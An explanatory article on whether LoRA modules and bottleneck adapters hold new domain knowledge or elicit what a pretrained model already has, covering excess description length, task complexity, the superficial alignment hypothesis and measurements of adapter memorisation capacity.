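# Do adapters and LoRA modules hold domain knowledge, or only elicit what the pretrained model already has?

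## What an adapter is, and what it would mean for it to hold knowledge

An adapter is a small set of weights that developers add to a large neural network and train while the network's own weights stay fixed. Adapters are a common way to fit a general language model to a specific use, such as answering legal questions or writing code in one company's style. Biologists also use them on protein language models, which predict amino acids in protein sequences the way a language model predicts words in text. When an adapted model does well in its domain, its ability may come from the adapter, the original network, or the two together.

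A large language model owes most of its abilities to pretraining, in which it learns to predict words from their context in a huge and varied body of text. To improve it in one domain, developers train it further on data from that domain. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights, so each use needs its own complete copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that one copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights, takes 350 gigabytes, and that a hundred specialised copies would take about 35 terabytes.

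Parameter-efficient fine-tuning avoids this by training only a small set of weights and freezing the rest of the network, called the backbone. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for such methods, uses "adapter" for any method that trains few parameters and keeps them modular. In its notation, training searches for the new weights Φ that give the lowest error when combined with the frozen weights Θ. Because the error depends on both sets of weights, it is hard to tell which set holds the competence.

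### Bottleneck adapters and LoRA

In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted small layers called adapters into BERT, a text model from Google. BERT is a Transformer, a stack of similar layers that each contain an attention step and a feed-forward step, and they put an adapter after each of these steps. The adapter compresses the d numbers that represent a piece of text at that point to a smaller number m, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result to d numbers again. A skip connection then adds the original input. The adapter's weights start close to zero, so at first it passes its input on almost unchanged and the model behaves like the original. Each adapter has 2md + d + m weights. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the adapted model averaged 80.0 against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with new weights amounting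 to 3.6% of the model per task. Houlsby and colleagues also trained new normalisation parameters and a new output classifier for each task.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds no layers in sequence. Much of a Transformer's computation consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices, and Hu and colleagues left each such matrix W frozen and added to it the product of two thin trained matrices:

W + (α/r)BA

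If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and the constant α sets the strength of the update. For an input x, the output becomes Wx + (α/r)BAx. Matrix A reduces x to r numbers, and B expands them into a full-length correction, so the correction can vary in at most r independent directions. Training begins with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model starts out identical to the backbone.

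A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, LoRA's matrices A and B have 65,536 weights each, for a total of 131,072 trained weights, or 0.78% of the number in the full matrix. For a d by k matrix, the count at rank r is r(d + k), so it grows in proportion to the rank. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an 11,008 by 4,096 matrix in Meta's LLaMA2-7B, where rank 4 reduces the number of trained weights from 45,088,768 to 60,416.

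These numbers are small only compared with the backbone. At 16 bits per weight, 131,072 weights take up about 262 kilobytes, as much as the plain text of a short novel, and a LoRA module usually covers many matrices. An adapter's size therefore does not rule out its storing a good deal of knowledge, but experiments are needed to find out how much of this space training can fill.

An operator can keep a LoRA module separate from the backbone or merge it by adding the scaled product to W. Merging saves computation when the model runs, and subtracting the same product recovers W. A bottleneck adapter can't be merged this way because it has a nonlinear function in its middle. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a review covering language, image, speech and protein models, lists the ease of swapping modules on one unchanged backbone among LoRA's main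 advantages.

### Eliciting and teaching

Two hypothetical cases mark the ends of the range. In the first, someone makes up 1,000 names, gives each a random seven-digit telephone number, and trains an adapter until the model answers every query correctly. Each number carries about 23 bits of information, so the list holds about 23,000 bits that occur nowhere in the pretraining text. The backbone supplies the English and the ability to write digits, but the adapter must hold the numbers, because it is the only part that was trained on them.

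Suppose next that a backbone can work out the answers to multiple-choice chemistry questions, but tends to follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper does. An adapter trained on a few dozen examples makes it reply with a single letter. The backbone's score on an automatically marked test may then jump from near zero to a high value, even though the adapter contains no knowledge of chemistry.

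The format adapter elicits, meaning that it makes the model show a capability its weights already contain. The telephone adapter teaches, meaning that it adds information or skill the model lacked. Scores before and after training do not distinguish eliciting from teaching. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that both can start from the same performance without examples, because a latent capability may look just like an absent one in the model's behaviour.

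In a strict sense, a language model may "already contain" even the correct telephone list, because it gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sequence of words and could produce the list by luck. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore look at what a model can produce in practice, with a finite budget for sampling, search and further training. On this view, a model can already produce a proof that it gets right once in a hundred attempts, but not a thousand correct random numbers. What counts as elicitation then depends on the budget, so a claim that an adapter "only elicits" is incomplete without a stated budget.

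The training method also doesn't settle whether an adapter teaches or elicits. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given target answers token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. Reinforcement learning (RL) here means training a model on its own sampled answers, each scored by a reward. Li and Liu reject equating SFT with eliciting and RL with teaching, although people often think of SFT as imitation and RL as discovery. SFT's target answers may contain new facts or only a new format. RL for language models usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the pretrained model. In the ideal solution to this training problem, a rare answer becomes more likely than a common one when its reward is higher by more than β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between their original probabilities. An answer that was a thousand times rarer needs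 a reward about 6.9β higher. When β is small, RL can therefore take a model from almost never giving an answer to almost always giving it, without adding any behaviour that was out of reach before.

Most real domains lie between the telephone list and the answer format. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), a paper on removing selected knowledge from trained models, contrasts facts, which tend to be localised, with capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge work together and so spread more widely through the weights. Tax advice, for example, requires this year's rates, which may be new to the model; skill in applying a rule to an untidy case, which the model may partly have; and the layout of a written opinion, which it has probably seen many times. One adapter can store the rates, strengthen the skill and select the layout, and a single test score will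 combine all three effects. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much of a domain the adapter holds, and which parts, than to expect a yes or no answer.

### Why detaching an adapter proves little

A simple experiment seems to test whether an adapter holds knowledge by measuring the model with the adapter and then without it. Houlsby and colleagues did something close to this when they removed all the trained adapters from BERT without any retraining. Accuracy fell to 37% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and to 69% on CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical. A program that always gives the most common answer scores as much. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the competence had been in the adapters.

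Removing a module cannot show whether it held knowledge or only elicited it, because the trained behaviour disappears in both cases. Training never changed the backbone, so removing an unmerged LoRA module always returns the model exactly to its earlier state. The model loses the telephone numbers, and it also loses the single-letter format, so its chemistry score collapses even though the model still has its knowledge of chemistry. The BERT figures are harder to interpret because the normalisation parameters and the classifier that Houlsby and colleagues had trained alongside the adapters stayed in place. The classifier then received signals quite unlike those it was trained on. Accuracy at the level of guessing therefore shows that the trained parts depend on one another, but it does not show how much BERT could do with a classifier trained without the adapters.

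The cases differ in what it takes to restore the behaviour once the adapter is removed. One line of instruction in the prompt may be enough to restore the format, as may a few examples or a new adapter trained on other questions. A prompt helps restore the telephone list only if it contains the numbers, and training on 900 of the entries gives no clue to the other 100. This suggests, as a working definition, that an adapter held whatever someone must supply again from outside once it is removed.

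Measuring how much training it takes to recover a capability requires a fixed amount of training data and a point of comparison. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use both to test capabilities they have removed from language models. They fine-tune every model on the same small sample from the removed domain, 512 sequences or about half a million tokens in their larger experiments, and record the best result. They compare this with the result for a model whose pretraining data left the domain out, because any model will learn something from fresh data. If a model without its adapter recovers no faster than one that was never trained on the domain, then little of the capability was left in the backbone. Much faster recovery means that the backbone had most or all of the competence all along.

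### What depends on the answer

In practice, the answer affects whether developers can confine knowledge of a risky domain to a removable part of the model. The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and Roland and colleagues propose giving trusted users a model with the sensitive module and everyone else a model without it. A set of LoRA modules on one shared backbone would do this with few extra resources. But they caution that LoRA may lack the capacity for capabilities that normally require pretraining, and their own method builds the modules into the network from the start of pretraining.

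Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* that hazardous and general knowledge share the same weights in an ordinary pretrained model. Their method works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. It adds new experts, moves the hazardous knowledge into them by further training, and removes them before release, leaving a backbone without that knowledge. Detaching a plain adapter leaves a model without the domain knowledge only if the backbone already lacked it, because detaching the adapter cannot remove anything the backbone learned in pretraining.

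Commercial designs rest on the same assumption. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that keeps adapters with professional knowledge inside protected hardware and runs the backbone on untrusted machines. The design's premise is that this knowledge is valuable but compact, so a small adapter can encode it and the data's owner can share or revoke it as a unit. This is plausible for a confidential price list, but the operator of the untrusted machines may already have, in the backbone, most of the general legal or medical skill that an adapter seems to protect. Donoway and colleagues describe a corresponding safety risk, which is that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with very little data and computation, whereas having to teach the model a new capability is a higher and more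 predictable barrier.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known version of the view that further training mostly elicits what a model already has, in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the later training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 chosen prompts and responses, and human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%.

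This is good evidence that a little data can bring out a lot, but weaker evidence about adapters and domains. Zhou and colleagues trained all the weights, and their judges rated general helpfulness. The experiment did not try to put new facts into the model, so it could not show that fine-tuning fails to do so. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) adds that the hypothesis never had a precise definition. Its supporters variously cite results achieved with few examples, few trained parameters or clever prompts alone. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more training, which it should not do if the knowledge were already there.

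The original LoRA paper is compatible with both views. In one layer of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a rank-4 update mostly reinforced directions that were present but not prominent in the pretrained weights W, and that the update was about 21.5 times as strong as W along those directions. They took this as a sign that LoRA may amplify features that the model learned but did not emphasise in pretraining. However, they did not expect a small rank to suffice for every task, and gave the example of a task in a different language from the pretraining data.

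Researchers have several ways to test whether an adapter holds knowledge or only elicits it. They can count the bits that training adds to the weights, or look for the shortest program that brings a pretrained model to a given score. They can train adapters on invented facts until the adapters can hold no more, reduce the number of trained weights until a skill fails to appear, or compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on unfamiliar material. They can also replace the backbone with random weights or another model, inspect the adapted network directly, or combine adapters that were trained separately. Protein models allow some of the same tests outside human language. The most direct test for safety is to withhold or remove a capability and then measure how much training it takes to bring it back.

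## Formal measures that separate eliciting from teaching

Scores before and after training look the same whether training elicits a capability or teaches it, so two groups have tried to measure the information involved. Donoway and colleagues count the bits that training moves from the examples into the weights, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given score. Either number should be small when the backbone already has the capability and large when an adapter has to supply it. Both measures rely on the link between prediction and compression.

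### Codelength and excess description length

If a model gives a text probability p, an ideal code based on the model's predictions needs −log₂ p bits to transmit it. This number is the text's codelength. An answer with probability one half takes 1 bit, and one with probability one eighth takes 3. Language model training reduces this same quantity as its loss, so a loss curve also shows how many bits each new example takes. A loss of 0.05 bits on yes-or-no questions means that the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 97%.

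Donoway and colleagues explain their measure with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a set of questions and answers, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a pretrained model and have agreed on every detail of how to train it. Alice wants Bob to have the model she has trained, but sending the weights could take billions of bits. Instead, she encodes the first answer using the pretrained model's predictions and sends that. Bob decodes it with his copy, and both train on the example, so their models stay identical. They repeat this for each remaining answer. The higher the probability the model gives an answer, the fewer bits Alice has to send, and a well-predicted answer takes almost none. After the last answer, Bob can make more passes over the data without any further message.

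The length of Alice's whole message is called the prequential codelength, from "predictive sequential". If the backbone is frozen, Bob ends up with a copy of the adapter, so the message fully describes the adapter to anyone who has the backbone, the questions and the training code. However, some of these bits pay for answers that even the finished model can't predict. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts them:

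EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the codelength of answer i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average codelength on new questions of the same kind. On a graph, EDL is the area between the loss curve of the first pass and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

A measure of absorbed information should not be negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is zero or more on average if no training step, on average, makes the model worse at the population of questions from which the examples come. Under this assumption, the final model should predict new answers at least as well as every earlier version did, so no term in the sum is negative on average. Small training steps, or stopping before the model overfits, usually satisfy the assumption. Very large steps or long training on a small dataset may break it, and a negative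 EDL then shows that the model has become worse at new questions. A single measurement can also fall slightly below zero by chance.

### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Suppose an adapter trains on 100 yes-or-no questions and the loss starts at 1 bit per question, the same as random guessing. One example is enough for the model to do the task, so the loss drops to 0.05 bits and stays there. Alice sends 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 bits. Encoding the same answers with the final model would take 100 × 0.05 = 5 bits, so the EDL is 0.95 bits.

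If the loss instead falls evenly from 1 bit to 0.05 over the whole set, it averages 0.525 bits, so Alice sends 52.5 bits and the EDL is about 47.5 bits. The two models start and finish at the same loss, but the slower one has learned fifty times as much from the data. The speed of the drop therefore suggests whether the adapter has elicited a capability (fast) or taught one (slow).

Suppose a model gives equal weight to eight possible rules for a task, and only one of them predicts "yes" for the first question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of one eighth. If "yes" is the correct answer, it takes 3 bits to encode and rules out the other seven rules. Donoway and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to explain how a single example can select a capability that the model already has.

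If a coin toss decides every answer, nothing in the training set helps with new questions. Alice sends about 100 bits, the final model would also need about 100 bits, and the EDL is about zero. This holds only if training stops in time, because a model that memorises the 100 answers may become overconfident about new ones. If it always gives one answer a probability of 90% and is right half the time, its test loss is 1.74 bits per answer and the EDL is about −74 bits.

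EDL counts structure that generalises but misses memorised records, as the random answers show. Alice sends about 23,000 bits for the invented telephone list, but the final model would need just as many to encode the numbers for 1,000 new names. EDL is therefore only a few bits, for learning that each answer has seven digits, even though the adapter holds the entire list.

The count includes the records again if we subtract the final loss on the training answers instead of on new ones. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) divides the prequential codelength this way and treats the excess over that loss as the description length of the final model. By this measure, an adapter that has learned the telephone list perfectly has absorbed all 23,000 bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) argues that this excess, too, should be zero or more for any reasonable training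 procedure, because the final model has trained on all the answers and should fit them at least as well as earlier versions did. Checking whether an adapter contains confidential records requires this type of count or a direct measurement of memorised bits, such as the one in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026).

EDL can also understate knowledge that is useful only on rare inputs. If a rule saves 2 bits on one question in a hundred, learning it reduces the average loss by only 0.02 bits. Learning a narrow but dangerous skill could therefore barely change the average loss on a broad test set, so an evaluator would have to measure the skill on questions that require it.

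### How EDL changes with more data

A single EDL value is hard to interpret because EDL has no natural scale. Its growth with dataset size is more informative. When one example is enough to elicit a capability, total EDL stays at 0.95 bits however many examples follow, so EDL per example falls from the start, to 0.095 bits with 10 examples and 0.0095 bits with 100.

Donoway and colleagues model teaching as a task with K separate concepts, each of which the model must see at least once. If learning a concept saves Δ bits on every later question about it, then after n random examples

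EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts worth 1 bit each, EDL per example is about 0.05 bits after 10 examples, peaks at 0.30 after about 179 and falls to 0.10 after 1,000. The rise before the fall is the sign of teaching. Early examples add little because the final model still fails on most new questions, and later ones add little because they repeat concepts the model knows.

Learning an answer format can obscure this pattern. The model learns a phrase such as "The answer is" within a few examples, which causes an early burst of EDL before the model has learned anything about the subject. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

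EDL also depends on the training procedure. Developers usually update a model after a batch of examples, and EDL uses the loss on each answer from before the update. If the quick learner above trains in batches of 32, its loss is 1 bit on each of the first 32 answers, and its EDL rises from 0.95 to 30.4 bits even though it starts with the same knowledge. A low learning rate has a similar effect. Comparisons between models or tasks therefore need to use the same training procedure. The present theory covers only supervised fine-tuning.

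### Experiments with prior knowledge and LoRA

*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests these predictions on several model families and sizes. The tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting and teaching show distinct EDL patterns, and eliciting takes orders of magnitude less information to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example bring out a large fraction of a model's best performance. An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, addressed the same question by counting trained parameters instead of bits.

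To test whether these patterns only reflect differences in task difficulty, Donoway and colleagues varied what the model already knew. In their preview of the experiments, they describe how first teaching a model a component skill, such as multiplication written with operators, turned a later teaching task into an eliciting task and reduced the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The later task stayed the same, so the difference must come from the model's prior knowledge. In another control, they shuffled the answers among the questions, and EDL fell to nearly zero even though training continued as usual.

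For adapters, this means the amount of competence a module holds depends on its backbone. Two adapters may be the same size, be trained on the same examples and reach the same score, yet one may contain many times as much generalisable information because its backbone lacked a skill the other backbone had.

*Bits That Count* also uses EDL, divided by the number of trained weights, to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues report that performance drops markedly above a threshold of more than 1 bit per weight for teaching, but only about 0.01 to 0.1 for eliciting. By these figures, a rank-16 LoRA module with 131,072 weights could absorb at least 131,000 bits of new structure before falling behind full fine-tuning, but only about 1,300 to 13,000 when eliciting.

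A limit on storage could explain the teaching threshold but not the eliciting threshold, because the same weights can hold at least ten times as much when the model learns something new. Donoway and colleagues call both thresholds empirical observations and leave their theoretical basis open. To use the thresholds, a developer has to know whether a task requires eliciting or teaching, which EDL measurements on smaller datasets may help determine.

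### Task complexity

EDL measures what training examples add to a model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead put a price on everything needed to adapt a model, whether it is data, an adapter or a prompt. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ, such as 90% accuracy, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches this score:

C(T_δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

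This extends Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. If the program may also read the weights θ of a pretrained model at no cost, the result is the conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ). The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks require a long program without a model but only a short one with a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can find at each program length, because they see no principled way to set a cutoff for "short".

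Their programs are Python scripts with any data they need, and the standard software libraries don't count toward a program's length. Some scripts contain training examples, compressed using the model, and fine-tune the model on them when they run. These scripts work like Alice's message, except that they must include the questions as well as the answers. Other scripts contain the finished weights of a LoRA module, at 16 bits each, or of a variant that learns the rank and precision of each matrix. The rest contain a compressed prompt with a few worked examples and, in one version, an explanation of the task. The code alone takes 2,832 bits for the programs that train on a subset of the data, 3,704 for the prompt programs and 8,376 for LoRA.

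Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two sizes of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43.

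Most of these bits may not concern the task. If the 4,358-bit program is one of the prompt programs, its code leaves only 654 bits for the prompt, enough for 28 random telephone numbers. A method for solving word problems seems unlikely to fit in that space. The backbone must have had the skill already, and the program made the model use it.

Larger programs are less conclusive evidence of eliciting, because a program can be much smaller than the pretraining data and still teach a model many facts. A program of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, took Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K. The main pretraining stage of Olmo3-7B used 23.7 terabytes of text, but 151 kilobytes could still hold about 50,000 telephone numbers.

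Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples at medium lengths, and LoRA modules only among the longest. An adapter's file size is thus a poor guide to how much information a task requires. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar point about a method that compresses the changes from fine-tuning to about 1 bit per weight. For SmolLM3 that is still 3 billion bits, while their whole GSM8K training set compresses to about 30 million. Anyone with the backbone and the training code could rebuild the fine-tuned model from the compressed training set.

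### Random, pretrained and post-trained weights

The same training data achieved little without pretraining. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their methods to Olmo3-7B with random weights, the best GSM8K score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% from the pretrained weights. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys simple rules such as using no commas, the best score was 26.6% from random weights and 68.5% from pretrained weights. The mathematics result is clearer because a model can satisfy some of the IFEval rules by accident. It shows that the adaptation data could not supply the skill by itself, though the data may still have added something to the pretrained model.

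Reaching the best score from pretrained weights could still take a large program. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. SmolLM3's score on GSM8K kept rising until the program reached about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), roughly the size of the full model.

Post-training, the stage that includes alignment, shortened these programs sharply. Beyond about 10,000 bits, program length made little difference to the post-trained models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe this as making what the model learned in pretraining easier to reach. But SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%, and no program they tried had taken the pretrained model that far. Its post-training used about 150 gigabytes of data, including problems based on GSM8K's training set. The shorter programs show that more of what the task requires is now in the weights, but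 not how much of it post-training elicited and how much it taught.

### Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples to see whether a few are enough. Performance in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions kept rising as a power of the number of examples. Among the errors in mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

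They also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 general examples from *LIMA* and another on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The *LIMA* model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers, it preferred the *LIMA* model's on 84.4% of the problems and the GSM8K model's on 0.24%. This weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis, which relied on preference judgements, because a judge can prefer a wrong answer for its style.

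Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis does not imply quick saturation. Their definition includes the target score, and the last few points on a task may require far more information than the first seventy. This fits both sets of results, since a few hundred bytes can bring out much of a skill while thousands of examples continue to improve it. But it also makes the hypothesis weaker than the version being criticized, because without a fixed limit on program length or score, the hypothesis is compatible with almost any learning curve.

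The reply doesn't cover new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after the model's pretraining data ended. They found that a model already trained on multi-step questions could learn these events and use them in its reasoning more effectively than the plain pretrained model. Neither model can have learned about these events in pretraining, whatever fine-tuning does for mathematics.

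Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its output layer alone, the matrix that turns its internal representation into probabilities for the next token. They froze everything else and trained this layer to imitate an aligned model. The words whose probabilities changed were mainly stylistic. Reasoning tasks such as GSM8K needed changes beyond the output layer, so they concluded that alignment is not entirely superficial.

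Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the output-layer training on Olmo3-7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high scores. An output layer with 4,096 inputs and 100,000 possible tokens is large, at about 410 million weights. The researchers also see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a single linear layer can read out.

This second reply is convincing about eliciting. A prompt affects the computation in every layer and can raise a mathematics score without changing the weights, so if an output layer fails to produce the same gain, that doesn't show the gain required new knowledge. Chen and colleagues measure where in the network a change must occur, not how much information it contains. A LoRA module in the middle layers could therefore go beyond their definition of superficial and still only elicit what the pretrained model already has.

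### What upper bounds cannot show

No algorithm can compute task complexity in general. Any program that reaches a given score provides only an upper bound, because a shorter one may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to improve their bounds by combining a few training examples with a few trained weights. They failed, and could not tell whether the existing programs were close to optimal or the new method was poor.

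A very short program that works is strong evidence that the backbone holds most of the skill, but failing to find one doesn't show that the skill is absent, since someone may later find a better prompt or training method. Similarly, a high EDL may overestimate how much information a model needs, because better examples or a more efficient training procedure might achieve the same result with fewer bits.

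A short program can also be hard to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits in the finished program but not the data and computation used to produce it. Their LoRA modules for GSM8K were trained on an extended set of 395,000 examples, which don't count towards the length. Adding the capability may take only a small download if someone has already made the module, but much more data and computation if not.

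They suggest using I(T_δ; θ) to assess the risk of releasing model weights. A low value for a dangerous task would mean that the weights make the task only a little easier. But calculating it requires the length of the shortest program that performs the task without any pretrained model, which they have no good way to estimate. Their experiments measure only the conditional part, the program length when the model is available, so they can show that a task is easy with the model but can't measure how much easier the model makes it.

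## How much new information an adapter can store

An adapter of a few hundred bytes can be enough to bring out a skill that the backbone already has. When the backbone has none of the needed information, as with the invented telephone list, the adapter must store all of it, so its capacity limits how much the model can learn. Capacity also limits how much private data an adapter can leak, which matters because people share adapters trained on data they would not publish, such as clinical notes.

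*Memorization for Good* (2023) describes an early sign that a few trained numbers can store data that the pretrained model did not already contain. Training adjusted only 1,000 numbers, which moved the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, along random directions. The model still learned random orderings of bytes perfectly in under 1,000 passes.

### The random-token test

Ordinary text is a poor measure of capacity because a model may predict a sentence well either because it has stored the sentence or because it knows English. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) avoided this problem by training whole models on random tokens. Tan, Du and Feng (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*) applied the method to adapters.

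Each of their training sequences has 64 tokens, drawn independently from a set of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11, a token carries 11 bits and a sequence 704. A model that knows nothing about a sequence needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it, so any saving must come from memory:

memorised bits = 704 − codelength, or zero if this is negative

The total an adapter has stored is the sum of the memorised bits over all sequences. Tan and colleagues repeated the training with larger sets of sequences and took the highest total as the adapter's capacity. EDL would include almost none of these bits, as with the telephone list.

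A pretrained backbone encodes random sequences inefficiently because it was trained on real text. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model from Alibaba with half a billion weights, uses 1,068 bits to encode an average random sequence. The adapter has to remove an excess of 364 bits before the test counts anything as memorised, so the method tends to underestimate storage. As a check, the researchers scored 1,024 sequences that the adapters were not trained on and found less than 0.25 memorised bits in each.

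The amount stored leveled off as the training set grew. A rank-16 adapter with 197,000 weights stored 620,000 bits when its training set contained 1.4 million bits, the same amount at 2.9 million, and 653,000 at 5.8 million.

### Bits per trained weight

Most of these measurements used a tiny backbone of 2.2 million weights, which made very long training practical. Tan and colleagues found the following capacities after 256,000 training steps. "MLP" means the feed-forward part of a Transformer layer.

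| Trained part | Trained weights | Bits per trained weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, MLP only, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA, attention only, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Prompt tuning | 36,000 | 0.19 |

A LoRA weight stores between half and seven eighths as much information as a weight in full fine-tuning. The amount also depends on where the adapter sits in the model. With almost the same number of weights, the MLP adapter stored 51% more per weight than the attention adapter. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where MLP adapters stored 2.27 bits per weight and attention adapters 0.53, but the attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate, so better settings might narrow it. One likely reason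 for the gap is that an MLP adapter directly changes the model's internal representation at the token it is predicting from, while an attention adapter can act only through weighted averages over earlier tokens.

Prompt tuning trains a set of vectors that are added before the input like extra words, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stored about one sixteenth as much as a LoRA module of the same size. That makes it a poor way to teach new facts, but it may still be a good way to elicit a skill, since doing so takes few bits.

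An adapter on a backbone with random weights can store as much as one on a pretrained backbone if training can also adjust the scale of the backbone's outputs, so this capacity does not seem to come from pretraining.

The researchers could only run shorter training on larger models. After 16,000 steps, rank-1 adapters stored 2.22 bits per weight on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.00 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both figures were still rising, and the one for Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 2.53 after 64,000 steps.

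Tan and colleagues use these results to estimate the capacity of a rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion weights. LLaMA2-7B, for example, has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three MLP matrices of 11,008 by 4,096. At rank 16, LoRA adds 131,072 weights to each attention matrix and 241,664 to each MLP matrix, or about 1.25 million per layer and 40 million in all. At 2 bits each, these weights can hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes of incompressible data. That is enough for about 3.4 million random seven-digit telephone numbers at 23 bits each. The adapter's file takes 80 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, about eight times this capacity. The estimate extrapolates from much smaller models, but longer training would probably raise it.

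### Comparison with whole models

Morris and colleagues found that GPT-style models trained from scratch on random tokens store about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision does not store more information. The 3.95 bits per weight measured for full fine-tuning is close to their result, which suggests that the adapter measurements are sound too.

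Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store, whereas random tokens test verbatim storage. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, university, employer and other attributes, and trained models from scratch on short biographies. The models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, in a form that let them answer questions about a person, not just recite the biography. This took about 1,000 encounters with each fact, often in different wording. With 100 encounters, the figure fell to 1 bit. It fell much further when only an eighth of the training text contained useful facts. Most developers train adapters for only a few passes over their data, so in practice an adapter may hold far less than its capacity.

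Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. The rank-16 adapter's 80 million bits are about 1/175 of that. That many bits could cover the facts of a specialised field, but they are far too few to replace what the backbone learned in pretraining.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two whole-model results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. But the number depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight in a version of the test where Transformers memorise random labels.

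When the task required teaching the model new information, Donoway and colleagues found that LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning somewhere above 1 bit per weight. That is close to these limits, so insufficient capacity is a plausible cause.

### What SFT and GRPO store

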